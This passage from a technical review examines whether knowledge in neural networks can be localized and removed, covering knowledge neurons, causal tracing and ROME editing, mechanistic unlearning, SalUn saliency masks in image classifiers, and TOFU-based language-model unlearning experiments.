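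Even knowing which neurons store a sentence may not be enough to remove it cleanly. Ghosal and colleagues split a model's MLP neurons into two groups, then trained one group only on repeated text and the other only on all other text. They therefore knew which neurons had learned from the repeated text, but switching those neurons off still made the model worse at ordinary text, and the damage grew as training went on. They attribute this to the two groups adapting to each other during training, so that the neurons trained on other text come to rely on those trained on repeated text.

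## Locating and editing facts

Researchers don't know in advance where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, so they have to infer the location from experiments. These experiments can show three different things about a part of the model. The part influences the answer if changing it changes the answer. It stores the fact if its weights hold the link between Ireland and Dublin. It is editable if changing it reliably makes the model give a new answer. Evidence for one of these properties is often taken as evidence for another, but a part can have one without the others, just as a computer's power switch influences everything on the screen without storing any of it.

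### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words and has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they applied integrated gradients to one neuron's activation at a time to estimate its contribution to the probability of the correct answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most phrasings of the same fact, which left about four per fact, mostly in the top layers. That count depends on their cut-off, which they adjusted until each type of fact averaged between two and five neurons.

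The selection was repeated using activation size as the score. The table compares the results. A relation is a type of fact, such as "capital of".

| Average number of neurons | Integrated gradients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Selected per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Ranking by activation selects about half the same neurons for two unrelated facts, because those neurons are active most of the time. Their average activation was 2.47 on text that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text, while the neurons selected by integrated gradients averaged 0.49 and −0.02.

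Dai and colleagues do not report how many neurons the two scores share for the same fact, but their table implies a minimum difference. For two facts with different relations, the activation selections share 1.83 more neurons than the integrated-gradients selections do. Each of these extra neurons must be missing from the integrated-gradients selection for at least one of the two facts. So on average, at least 0.9 of the four neurons that activation selects for a fact, or nearly a quarter, are missing from the integrated-gradients selection. The true difference is probably much larger, since the two selections had very different effects. Switching off the integrated-gradients neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29% of its original value, compared with 1.5% for the activation neurons.

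That 29% is good evidence that the neurons influence the model's output, but weak evidence that they store the fact. When only one neuron's activation changes, integrated gradients measures the effect of switching that neuron off, so the method had already selected the neurons for roughly the effect that the test then found.

The same procedure also finds "knowledge neurons" for grammar. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to BERT's choice between words like "this" and "these". They found one neuron for singular nouns and one for plural nouns, in the same top layers as the neurons for facts and about as sharply localized. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of sentences. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which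 often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

### Different scores, different depths

Integrated gradients needs many passes through the model for each neuron. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) compared eight scores that need only one pass per sentence. For each score, they set the weights of the ten MLP neurons it selected to zero and remeasured the probability of the correct answer. The answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months.

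| Score used to select ten neurons | Probability of the answer, Llama-7B | Probability of the answer, GPT2-large |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Increase in the answer's log probability | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Increase in the answer's probability | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Log probability of the answer from the neuron's output alone | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Activation size divided by the answer's rank in the neuron's output | 13.0% | 4.0% |
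| Answer's rank in the neuron's output | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Length of the outgoing weight vector | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| Activation size times length of the outgoing vector | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Activation size | 22.9% | 8.6% |

The last three scores don't depend on which word is the answer, and removing the neurons they selected had almost no effect or made the answer slightly more likely. One of them, activation times length, is essentially the activation score that did worst at finding sentences injected into 1% of a model's neurons.

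Yu and Ananiadou report which layers of Llama-7B, numbered 0 to 31, contain the neurons selected by the three best scores. The score based on the increase in probability selected neurons only in layers 23 to 31, while the two based on log probability also selected neurons as early as layer 17.

The difference comes from the scale. Suppose a neuron in a middle layer raises the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%, and a later neuron raises it from 20% to 30%. The later neuron contributes about eleven times as much on the probability scale (10 points against 0.9), but the earlier one contributes more than five times as much on the log scale, because it multiplied the probability by 10 and the later one only by 1.5. Deleting the neurons ranked highly by either score did similar damage, so two researchers could report different locations for Llama-7B's facts and each support their claim with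 an experiment.

All eight scores measure how much a neuron contributes directly to the output. Yu and Ananiadou also searched the shallower layers for neurons that act indirectly, by helping to activate the direct contributors. Zeroing 1,000 of these indirect neurons in Llama-7B lowered the answer's probability by 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons. Zeroing 300 direct contributors, most of them in attention layers, lowered it by 99.6%. Deletion can therefore show that the model needs both groups, but not which of them stores the fact. The comparison of scores did not include integrated gradients or causal tracing.

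### Neurons that recur across facts

If a neuron stores one fact, it should not rank near the top in importance for unrelated facts. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) tested this in the 12-layer, 124-million-weight GPT-2 Small, using integrated gradients to rank neurons in the final MLP layer on 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

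Balogh then zeroed each prompt's top 20 neurons, and the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "and", and removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied. They therefore influence the output strongly without holding the facts.

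The rise is still puzzling because, if the score evaluates neurons one at a time, only neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability should get a high positive value. Perhaps the ranking also included neurons that lowered the answer's probability, or perhaps the 20 neurons interact when removed together. In either case, a high rank did not mean that a neuron was supplying the fact.

This finding covers one layer of one small model. Balogh searched the other 11 layers for a similar group of control neurons and found none. The model has mostly settled on its candidates by the final layer, so it would not be surprising if that layer mainly adjusted them. Balogh accepts earlier findings that MLPs in middle layers promote the correct answer, and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The experiment shows that integrated gradients can select neurons that do not store the answer,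 but not how often this happens.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that do seem specific to one subject. They gave the model varied prompts about each of 200 well-known people and places, and looked for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each name. For 99% of the names, that neuron was in the first six layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12% of its normal level, while recall of facts about Trump stayed above 99%. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 names.

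They also tried to use these neurons to restore knowledge. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average internal state for a name, and set the neuron for the missing name to its usual value. The correct answer was then among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they used the neuron for a different name. This is a strong result, although it covers only 109 questions that the model could already answer, about names whose neurons had passed the first test. The effects were weaker in the six other models.

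Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to knowledge, which fits the evidence better than describing them as storage. A neuron that represents "this is Obama" could enable later layers to retrieve his spouse or birthplace without itself storing either fact. Editing such a neuron would probably affect the model's recall of all facts about Obama.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a method for finding the internal states that carry a fact through a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they record all the internal states while the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore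 one state from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carries information the model needs for the answer.

On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

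A restored state shows where information is available but not which weights put it there, because the state at layer 15, for example, contains contributions from every earlier layer. To test the MLPs' role more directly, Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, so the model apparently needs the later MLPs to turn the subject's name into the answer.

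They then tested the idea on weights with an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is the matrix's usual input for the subject, such as the Space Needle. The method searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

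The matrix C summarizes the layer's typical inputs, and including it keeps the change to other stored associations small. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. On a standard test with 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best in the layers it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used ROME to edit 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, in nine different layers per fact. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase.

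The correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The paper also calculates how much of the variation in success each factor could explain.

| Used to predict the success of a ROME edit | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing result at that layer | 1.6% |
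| Both | 94.8% |

The first figure, for how much the layer explains, is probably so large mainly because edits to the last layer failed. Average success was above 96% in every other layer tested, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to explain.

Hase and colleagues got similar results on tasks where success varied more. These tasks were erasing the fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like the one in causal tracing. They also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers with a limit on how far each weight could move. The choice of layer now explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained at most another 3.2%. The erasure result matters most for unlearning, since one would expect a fact's location to help most when the aim is to remove it. Tracing was no more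 helpful when they looked only at facts it had placed in a few layers.

Tracing helped with editing by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token instead of another. But the tracing result for a particular fact barely helped in choosing which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested short English statements and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

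### Overriding a fact where it is not stored

This is likely because an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the answer. As a simplified example, suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for "Seattle". An edit in layer 6 that adds 12 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without changing the weights that produce "Seattle".

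ROME's formula does not require the old answer to come from the edited layer. The method calculates v to produce the new answer, whatever the layer contributed before. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They call this a hypothesis, and a surprising one, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

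Overriding also explains why a successful edit is poor evidence that the model stored something where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports an experiment on making a model more truthful by editing its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The researchers picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. For five of the 24, editing that single head worked as well as editing 16 heads together, though none of the five carried a strong signal of whether a statement was true. Because several heads could be edited equally well, success with one does not identify it as the place where the information is stored.

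A model may also have several routes to the same fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers through which Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B must process a name to recall a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's name through only a few layers. At the skipped layers, they used internal states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need to process Merkel's name in the skipped layers.

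Hochman and colleagues found that recalling most facts required more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. In one example, layers 4 and 8 were enough. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a necessary step in processing the name, even if the edited layer does not store the fact. Alternative sets would also make deletion less reliable, because a model that can no longer use one set might recover the fact through another. However, the researchers found these alternatives by replacing internal states, and a model may not switch to them by itself.

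After an edit overrides a fact, the original can still appear when the model is prompted differently. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the capital of Canada is Rome. When they reversed the statement, the edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". They also edited the model to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The reversed statement is a demanding test, since a model might store the two directions separately. The toothache example shows a more serious failure, because the edit changed the response to a word and left the underlying knowledge largely in place.

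### Edits aimed at fact lookup

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that location does matter if the aim is to remove a fact permanently. In their view, causal tracing and similar methods, which they call output tracing, tend to pick out the parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because these affect the output most directly. Editing those parts may block one way of expressing the fact but leave others open. They therefore edited the MLPs that first look the fact up.

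To find those MLPs, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict which sport an athlete plays from the model's internal state, using 1,567 athletes. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the MLPs in those layers. General facts have too many possible answers for such a classifier, so for these they first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly to the output, then selected the MLPs that contribute most to those parts.

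The methods selected quite different weights. For one set of 16 general facts, causal tracing included 36% of the weights in the lookup MLPs, while attribution patching, a faster approximation of it, included only 9%.

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected weights, using selections of equal size for lookup, output tracing and a random control. The next table shows their results from trying to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. Lower is better in the first two results columns.

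| Weights trained | Correct on the original prompt | Correct on multiple choice | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After the weights selected by attribution patching were trained, the models never gave the right sport on the original prompt but still chose it in 77% of multiple-choice questions. They chose it much less often after the lookup edit, but training every weight worked nearly as well and lowered general-knowledge scores by less than two points. All the athletes in this test also shared one answer, so a model could do well by learning to avoid the word "basketball". The lookup edit scored well below the 25% expected from guessing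 among four sports.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other selection. They then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the lost accuracy returned after lookup edits, compared with as much as 63% after edits placed by causal tracing. After edits placed by output tracing, classifiers trained on the models' internal states could still identify the original sport in early layers with almost perfect accuracy, as one would expect if the edits had only overridden it.

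Lookup edits have a less clear advantage over edits with no particular target. They did best in the retraining test, but training all weights, all MLPs, random parts or random MLPs was competitive. In Gemma-2-9B, three of these baselines came close to lookup when classifiers were applied to the internal states. For general facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% of the lost accuracy regardless of where the edit was made, so that test could not distinguish the methods. On multiple-choice questions, however, lookup edits beat every alternative, including random MLPs.

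These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit produces the new answer and found that edits in many places do. Guo and colleagues also found that nearly every selection of weights worked on the original prompts, and they agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The choice of weights mattered mostly when they changed the form of the question or tried to recover the old answer. Overriding the old answer may be enough to correct a wrong capital city, but a company that has promised to delete a person's data needs to remove the information itself. The best evidence here that editing can do this comes from tests on a few dozen athletes, with three sports as the possible answers.

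## Saliency masks for unlearning in image classifiers

Small image classifiers make it easier to test whether unlearning depends on choosing the right weights, because researchers can retrain one from scratch without the unwanted images (the forget set) and compare it with the unlearned model. For one classifier, Fan and colleagues needed about 43 minutes to retrain and less than three to run SalUn, their unlearning method. SalUn trains only the weights that score highest on the forget set. In a later experiment, researchers trained a random selection of weights instead, and the forgotten class was just as easy to recover from inside the model as it was with SalUn's selection.

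### How SalUn works

Suppose the aim is to make a classifier forget cats. The forget set is then all the cat photos in the training data, and the retain set is everything else. SalUn first takes the loss on the cat photos with their correct labels and computes its average gradient g for each weight. It then compares the size of each gradient with a threshold γ to build a mask m:

m = 1 if |g| ≥ γ, otherwise m = 0

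Fan and colleagues usually set γ to the median, so the mask contains half of all the weights.

Next, SalUn gives each cat photo a random wrong label, such as "truck", and trains the model on these photos together with the retained ones, which keep their correct labels. The loss for this training is

L = (average loss on forget photos with wrong labels) + α × (average loss on retained photos)

where α sets how much the retained photos count. At each step, SalUn multiplies the change to every weight by its mask value, so weights outside the mask keep their original values.

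This is the plain gradient score described earlier. It doesn't use the retain set, so a weight that matters for every class can score as highly as one that matters only for cats. Only the second term of the loss protects the other classes.

### The original evidence for the mask

Fan and colleagues tested the mask mainly by comparing unlearning with and without it. They used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. After training to forget one class, the model misclassified 99.9% of that class's photos when the mask was used and 89.3% when it was not.

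They also made models forget a random tenth of the training photos. The gap from a retrained model, averaged over four measures, was 7.15 points without the mask and 1.15 with it. Nearly all the improvement came from one measure, a privacy test of whether an attacker can tell that a photo was in the training data. The unmasked model scored 37.4 on this test and the masked model 14.4, compared with 12.9 for the retrained model. On the forgotten photos, the masked and unmasked models were equally far from the retrained model in accuracy.

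These comparisons suggest that using a mask helps, but not that SalUn selects the right weights, since training any other half of the weights might have worked as well. Fan and colleagues tried a random mask when trying to make an image generator forget airplanes. Some of the generator's pictures turned into noise, and pictures of other classes got worse. But that comparison rests on a small set of sample pictures.

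Later studies found less benefit from the mask in classifiers. When Tran and Le (2025) added it to their own unlearning method in *WSS-CL*, the average gap to retraining stayed the same.

| Photos to forget | No mask | SalUn-style mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| 50% of CIFAR-10 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| 50% of CIFAR-100 | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

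The ordinary mask made the gap slightly larger in three of the four cases. The soft mask, which multiplies each change by a number between 0 and 1, did best in all four. But it also alters the size of every training step, so its advantage may not come from favouring the right weights.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that adding SalUn's mask to another method, AMUN, made little difference when the retained photos were available for training. The paper suggests that the mask helps when those photos are missing, because it stops training from changing weights that may have nothing to do with the forget set. A random mask would also limit the changes, so even if SalUn's mask does help, that would not show that the gradient had identified the right weights.

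### Changing only the mask

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They made ResNet-18 models forget one class at a time, covering all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred narrower classes in CIFAR-100. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

For each class, they started from the same trained model and used the same loss, learning rate and number of passes through the data. They changed only which weights they trained: the half with the largest average gradients (as in SalUn), a random half, the half with the highest diagonal Fisher scores, or all the weights.

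All four versions stopped the CIFAR-10 models from predicting the forgotten class, so training without a mask worked as well as SalUn on this measure. This differs from the result of Fan and colleagues' experiment, but the settings also differed, because they had searched for the best learning rate separately for each method.

A model that never answers "cat" may still represent cats internally. ResNet-18 summarizes each photo as 512 numbers, called features, just before its last layer. Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five photos from the forgotten class to make a prototype, then classified other photos from that class by the nearest prototype. The table shows the recovery rate, which is how often this gave the right class.

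| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Unlearned, SalUn mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Unlearned, random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Unlearned, Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Unlearned, all weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, none of the four versions lowered recovery by much more than one point, while recovery for the retrained model was more than 50 points lower. The unlearned models no longer used the label, but their features still grouped the photos together.

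*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. In a well-trained classifier, the features of images in the same class cluster around an average. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and each row points roughly towards that class's average. An image gets a high score for a class when its features line up with that class's row. After unlearning, the forgotten class's row no longer points at its cluster, so the model stops predicting that class, but the cluster is still there.

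Gao and colleagues confirmed that changing the last layer is enough to make a classifier fail on a chosen class. They trained only that layer, which holds about 0.05% of ResNet-18's weights, on random labels for one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93%. Every earlier layer was frozen, so the features could not have changed.

They also compared SalUn with unmasked random labelling, though not with a random mask. For each model, they trained a linear probe (a new linear classifier) on the model's features for all the classes, including the forgotten one. After unlearning one CIFAR-10 class, the probe recognized 92.6% of that class's photos with SalUn and 92.5% without a mask. The difference was at most 2.4 percentage points across their six settings, which included a third dataset and a larger network.

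Their results with the nearest class average were less consistent. After forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, recovery was 93.7% with SalUn and 80.3% without a mask. After forgetting three, it was 68.5% with SalUn and 73.2% without. So the two methods may not always leave features equally recoverable, but these results don't show that the mask reliably helps.

A model can score high on a probe without retaining information about the forgotten photos. Gao and colleagues' probe also recognized 77.4% of the forgotten class in a model retrained without that class, and Habbati and colleagues' probe recognized 91.8%. A network that learns to tell dogs from horses apparently develops features that can also pick out cats. On CIFAR-10, recovery from a prototype separates the unlearned and retrained models much better than probing does.

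### Testing whether two results are the same

An ordinary significance test can't establish that the mask makes no difference. It checks whether the observed difference is larger than chance would likely produce. With few or noisy measurements, it can miss a real difference, so a careless experiment could make any two methods look the same.

Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test made up of two one-sided tests. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 5 percentage points would count as equivalent, since recovery on CIFAR-10 already varied by 3 or 4 points between random seeds. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −5 points or lower, and the other whether they rule out +5 points or higher. If d is the average difference and s is its standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, both of these numbers must be large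 enough:

(d + 5) / s and (5 − d) / s

The researchers averaged the three seeds for each class, which left ten paired differences. With ten differences, both numbers must exceed about 1.83 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

On CIFAR-10, recovery with the SalUn mask was 0.6 points lower than with the random mask and 0.4 points lower than with all weights trained. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

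The CIFAR-100 results show why failing to find a difference doesn't establish equivalence. Recovery was 1.9 points lower with SalUn than with all weights trained, and an ordinary test found no significant difference. But the equivalence test didn't show that the two were equivalent either (p = 0.20). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be from about −8 to +4.5 points. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to settle the question. Recovery is also a poor measure of removal on CIFAR-100, since even an untrained network scored only about three points below the retrained one.

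They treat the linear probe as the deciding measure for CIFAR-100. Probe scores varied less, and all the mask comparisons passed the equivalence test on both datasets. But the test's 5-point margin is generous for this measure, because the gap between SalUn and retraining was only 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. The observed differences between masks were at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100, which is more convincing than the test result.

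On CIFAR-10, training on wrong labels barely changed how recoverable the class was, which left little room for any mask to improve the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that masks don't matter in general, and a good mask might still help a method that does remove information from the features.

A random mask of half the weights is also a fairly weak control, because it includes about half of the weights in SalUn's mask. If SalUn had found the right weights, half of them might have been enough for unlearning. Smaller masks give a stricter test, since a random 10% contains only about a tenth of the weights that SalUn would select at that size. Habbati and colleagues tried masks containing 10% to 70% of the weights on three classes. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random masks gave similar results at every size, and on CIFAR-100 neither was consistently better.

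One supporting result is that, after unlearning, most photos of a forgotten CIFAR-10 class received the same wrong label whether the researchers used SalUn's mask, a random mask or none. They attribute this to the arrangement of classes in the model's features, but the order of classes in the dataset is probably a simpler explanation. The wrong label was always the next one in that order: airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, the last class, became airplanes. On CIFAR-100, where the order is alphabetical, the same was true for nine of the ten classes tested when the researchers trained all the weights.

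This suggests that their supposedly random labels favoured the next class on the list. The comparison between masks is still fair if every version used the same labelling procedure, but the training may have differed from SalUn's.

### Two scores that agree on an ineffective choice

The gradient and Fisher scores selected nearly the same weights. Their masks shared 91% of their weights on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100, which correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.832 and 0.937, compared with 0.333 expected by chance. The overlap is high partly because the researchers squared each batch's average gradient instead of each photo's gradient, which brings the Fisher ranking closer to the mean-gradient one.

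The two scores agreed on which weights to select, but selecting a random half worked just as well for removing the class from the features. Their overlap therefore doesn't show that they independently located the class. The Fisher version also adds little independent evidence about unlearning, because it trained almost the same weights as SalUn.

Habbati and colleagues then asked whether SalUn's mask is specific to the class it is meant to remove. They compared the mask for each forgotten class with masks computed from other data. The next table gives the average Jaccard index.

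| Compared with the mask for the forgotten class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher mask for the same class | 0.832 | 0.937 |
| Gradient mask, same photos with random labels | 0.674 | 0.727 |
| Gradient mask for another class | 0.397 | 0.405 |
| Gradient mask for the retained photos | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| Expected by chance | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The researchers' specificity index, which is the overlap between masks for different classes after correction for chance, was 0.096 on CIFAR-10 and 0.107 on CIFAR-100. They point out that a class's mask resembles another class's mask about as much as it resembles a mask from the retained photos, and conclude that the masks are barely specific to a class.

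The overlaps alone don't establish this. The paper describes the masks for different classes as "highly overlapping", but an index of 0.40 is only a little above chance. It means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, while two random halves of the weights would share 50%. Such a small difference could mean that each class largely has its own weights, or that the rankings are mostly noise.

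One could distinguish these possibilities by splitting the cat photos into two groups and computing a mask from each. If the two cat masks overlapped much more than a cat mask and a dog mask do, the selection would be at least partly specific to cats. If they also overlapped by only about 0.40, the differences between classes would probably be noise. The paper does not report this comparison, and its closest test used randomly labelled photos. Scrambling the labels left at least 80% of the selected weights in place, so the selection depends heavily on which photos are used, whatever their labels. But because the photos stayed the same, this test can't show whether other photos of the same class would give a similar mask.

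The random control is better evidence that the mask does not isolate the weights that matter. The paper also reports that SalUn's masks overlap with random masks exactly as much as chance predicts, but this would be true of any mask, however well chosen.

### Late layers and the early-layer test

Habbati and colleagues attribute the small effect of mask choice to the location of the gradients. Before they applied any mask, the last two of ResNet-18's four blocks and its final classifying layer accounted for about 92% of the total squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that every mask therefore changes the same late part of the network. This fits their finding that, with every mask, unlearning changed internal activity mostly in the last block.

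But the paper's breakdown of the mask implies that those late parts also contain about 94% of the network's weights. A gradient spread evenly over all the weights would put about 94% of its squared size there, so 92% and 81% are not unusually high. SalUn's mask doesn't favour the last block either. On CIFAR-10, it includes 48% of that block's weights, slightly less than a random half would, and about two thirds of the weights in each of the first two blocks. The masks may have similar effects because any half of such a large network contains enough weights to change the label.

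The researchers tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the final layer and training only the earlier parts, which hold about 25% of the weights. If unlearning required changing the late layers' weights, this should have failed. Instead, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs.

| Model | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Recovery, CIFAR-10 | Recovery, CIFAR-100 |
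|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 98.0% | 92.5% | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Early layers only | 96.8% | 92.2% | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 91.8% | 87.4% | 41.5% | 25.5% |

Habbati and colleagues accept that this refutes part of their account, because a model can stop naming a class without any change to its late weights. Changing early weights alters the inputs to the frozen layers, and that is apparently enough to change the answer. Together with Gao and colleagues' experiment on the last layer, this shows that training either end of the network can suppress a label. As with edited facts, suppressing a label by training certain weights is not evidence that those weights had stored the class.

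In this test, the location of the trained weights also had a large effect on one measure, recovery. On CIFAR-100, recovery was 59.0% after training only the early layers, against 25.5% with SalUn's mask. The early-layer selection contained half as many weights, which may explain some of the difference, although tripling the learning rate barely changed the result.

SalUn's mask removed the CIFAR-100 classes less thoroughly than retraining did, although the two looked equal on recovery alone. A linear probe recognized the class about equally well after either kind of training, and in both cases better than in the retrained model. Changing the late layers moved the class's features enough that a prototype built from five photos failed to recognize it, but the class was still easy to separate from the others.

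### Individual photos and larger models

Habbati and colleagues studied only the forgetting of whole classes, in one small network. Forgetting individual photos is a different task. A model that forgets particular cat photos should still recognize cats, so it should keep the features that identify cats, and the main question is whether it still carries traces of those photos. Fan and colleagues' biggest improvement was on a privacy test for this task, and none of the work discussed here shows that a random mask would match it.

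Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2025) report in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that their way of selecting weights outperformed earlier ones on measures of unlearning and on test accuracy, and that it works well with several unlearning methods. If so, the choice of weights can matter for some goals, even though it did not affect whether a whole class remained in ResNet-18's features.

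The results may also not carry over to transformers or image generators, where gradients could be distributed differently. For language models, *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses controlled experiments to test whether restricting unlearning to selected weights helps.

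## Chosen, random and correct locations in language-model unlearning

If a language model stores certain knowledge in a limited set of weights, unlearning should do less damage when it changes only those weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues first compared three methods of selecting weights with random selection, which did about as well or better. They then taught models new facts by updating only weights they had chosen, so they knew the correct location. Restricting unlearning to those weights worked no better than restricting it to others.

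### Selected weights against random ones

Both experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 authors invented by GPT-4. Since the authors don't exist, any information a model has about them comes from the researchers' fine-tuning. The forget set was 10% of the questions, and the retain set was the rest. The models were LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct.

The researchers selected value vectors, their name for the outgoing weights of an MLP neuron. They trained the top 10% of these vectors to forget and froze everything else. They compared three selection methods:

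- Activations is the activation score from Chang and colleagues' injection test.
- MemFlex computes one gradient on the forget set and one on the retain set, both with random answers in place of the real ones. It selects vectors whose forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. The threshold for "different" was loose, a cosine similarity below 0.95.
- WAGLE starts from weight times gradient on the forget set and adjusts it for the effect on retained knowledge.

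For a weight w with gradients g₁ on the forget set and g₂ on the retain set, the WAGLE score is

wg₁ − g₁g₂/γ

where γ is the average curvature of the loss on the retain set.

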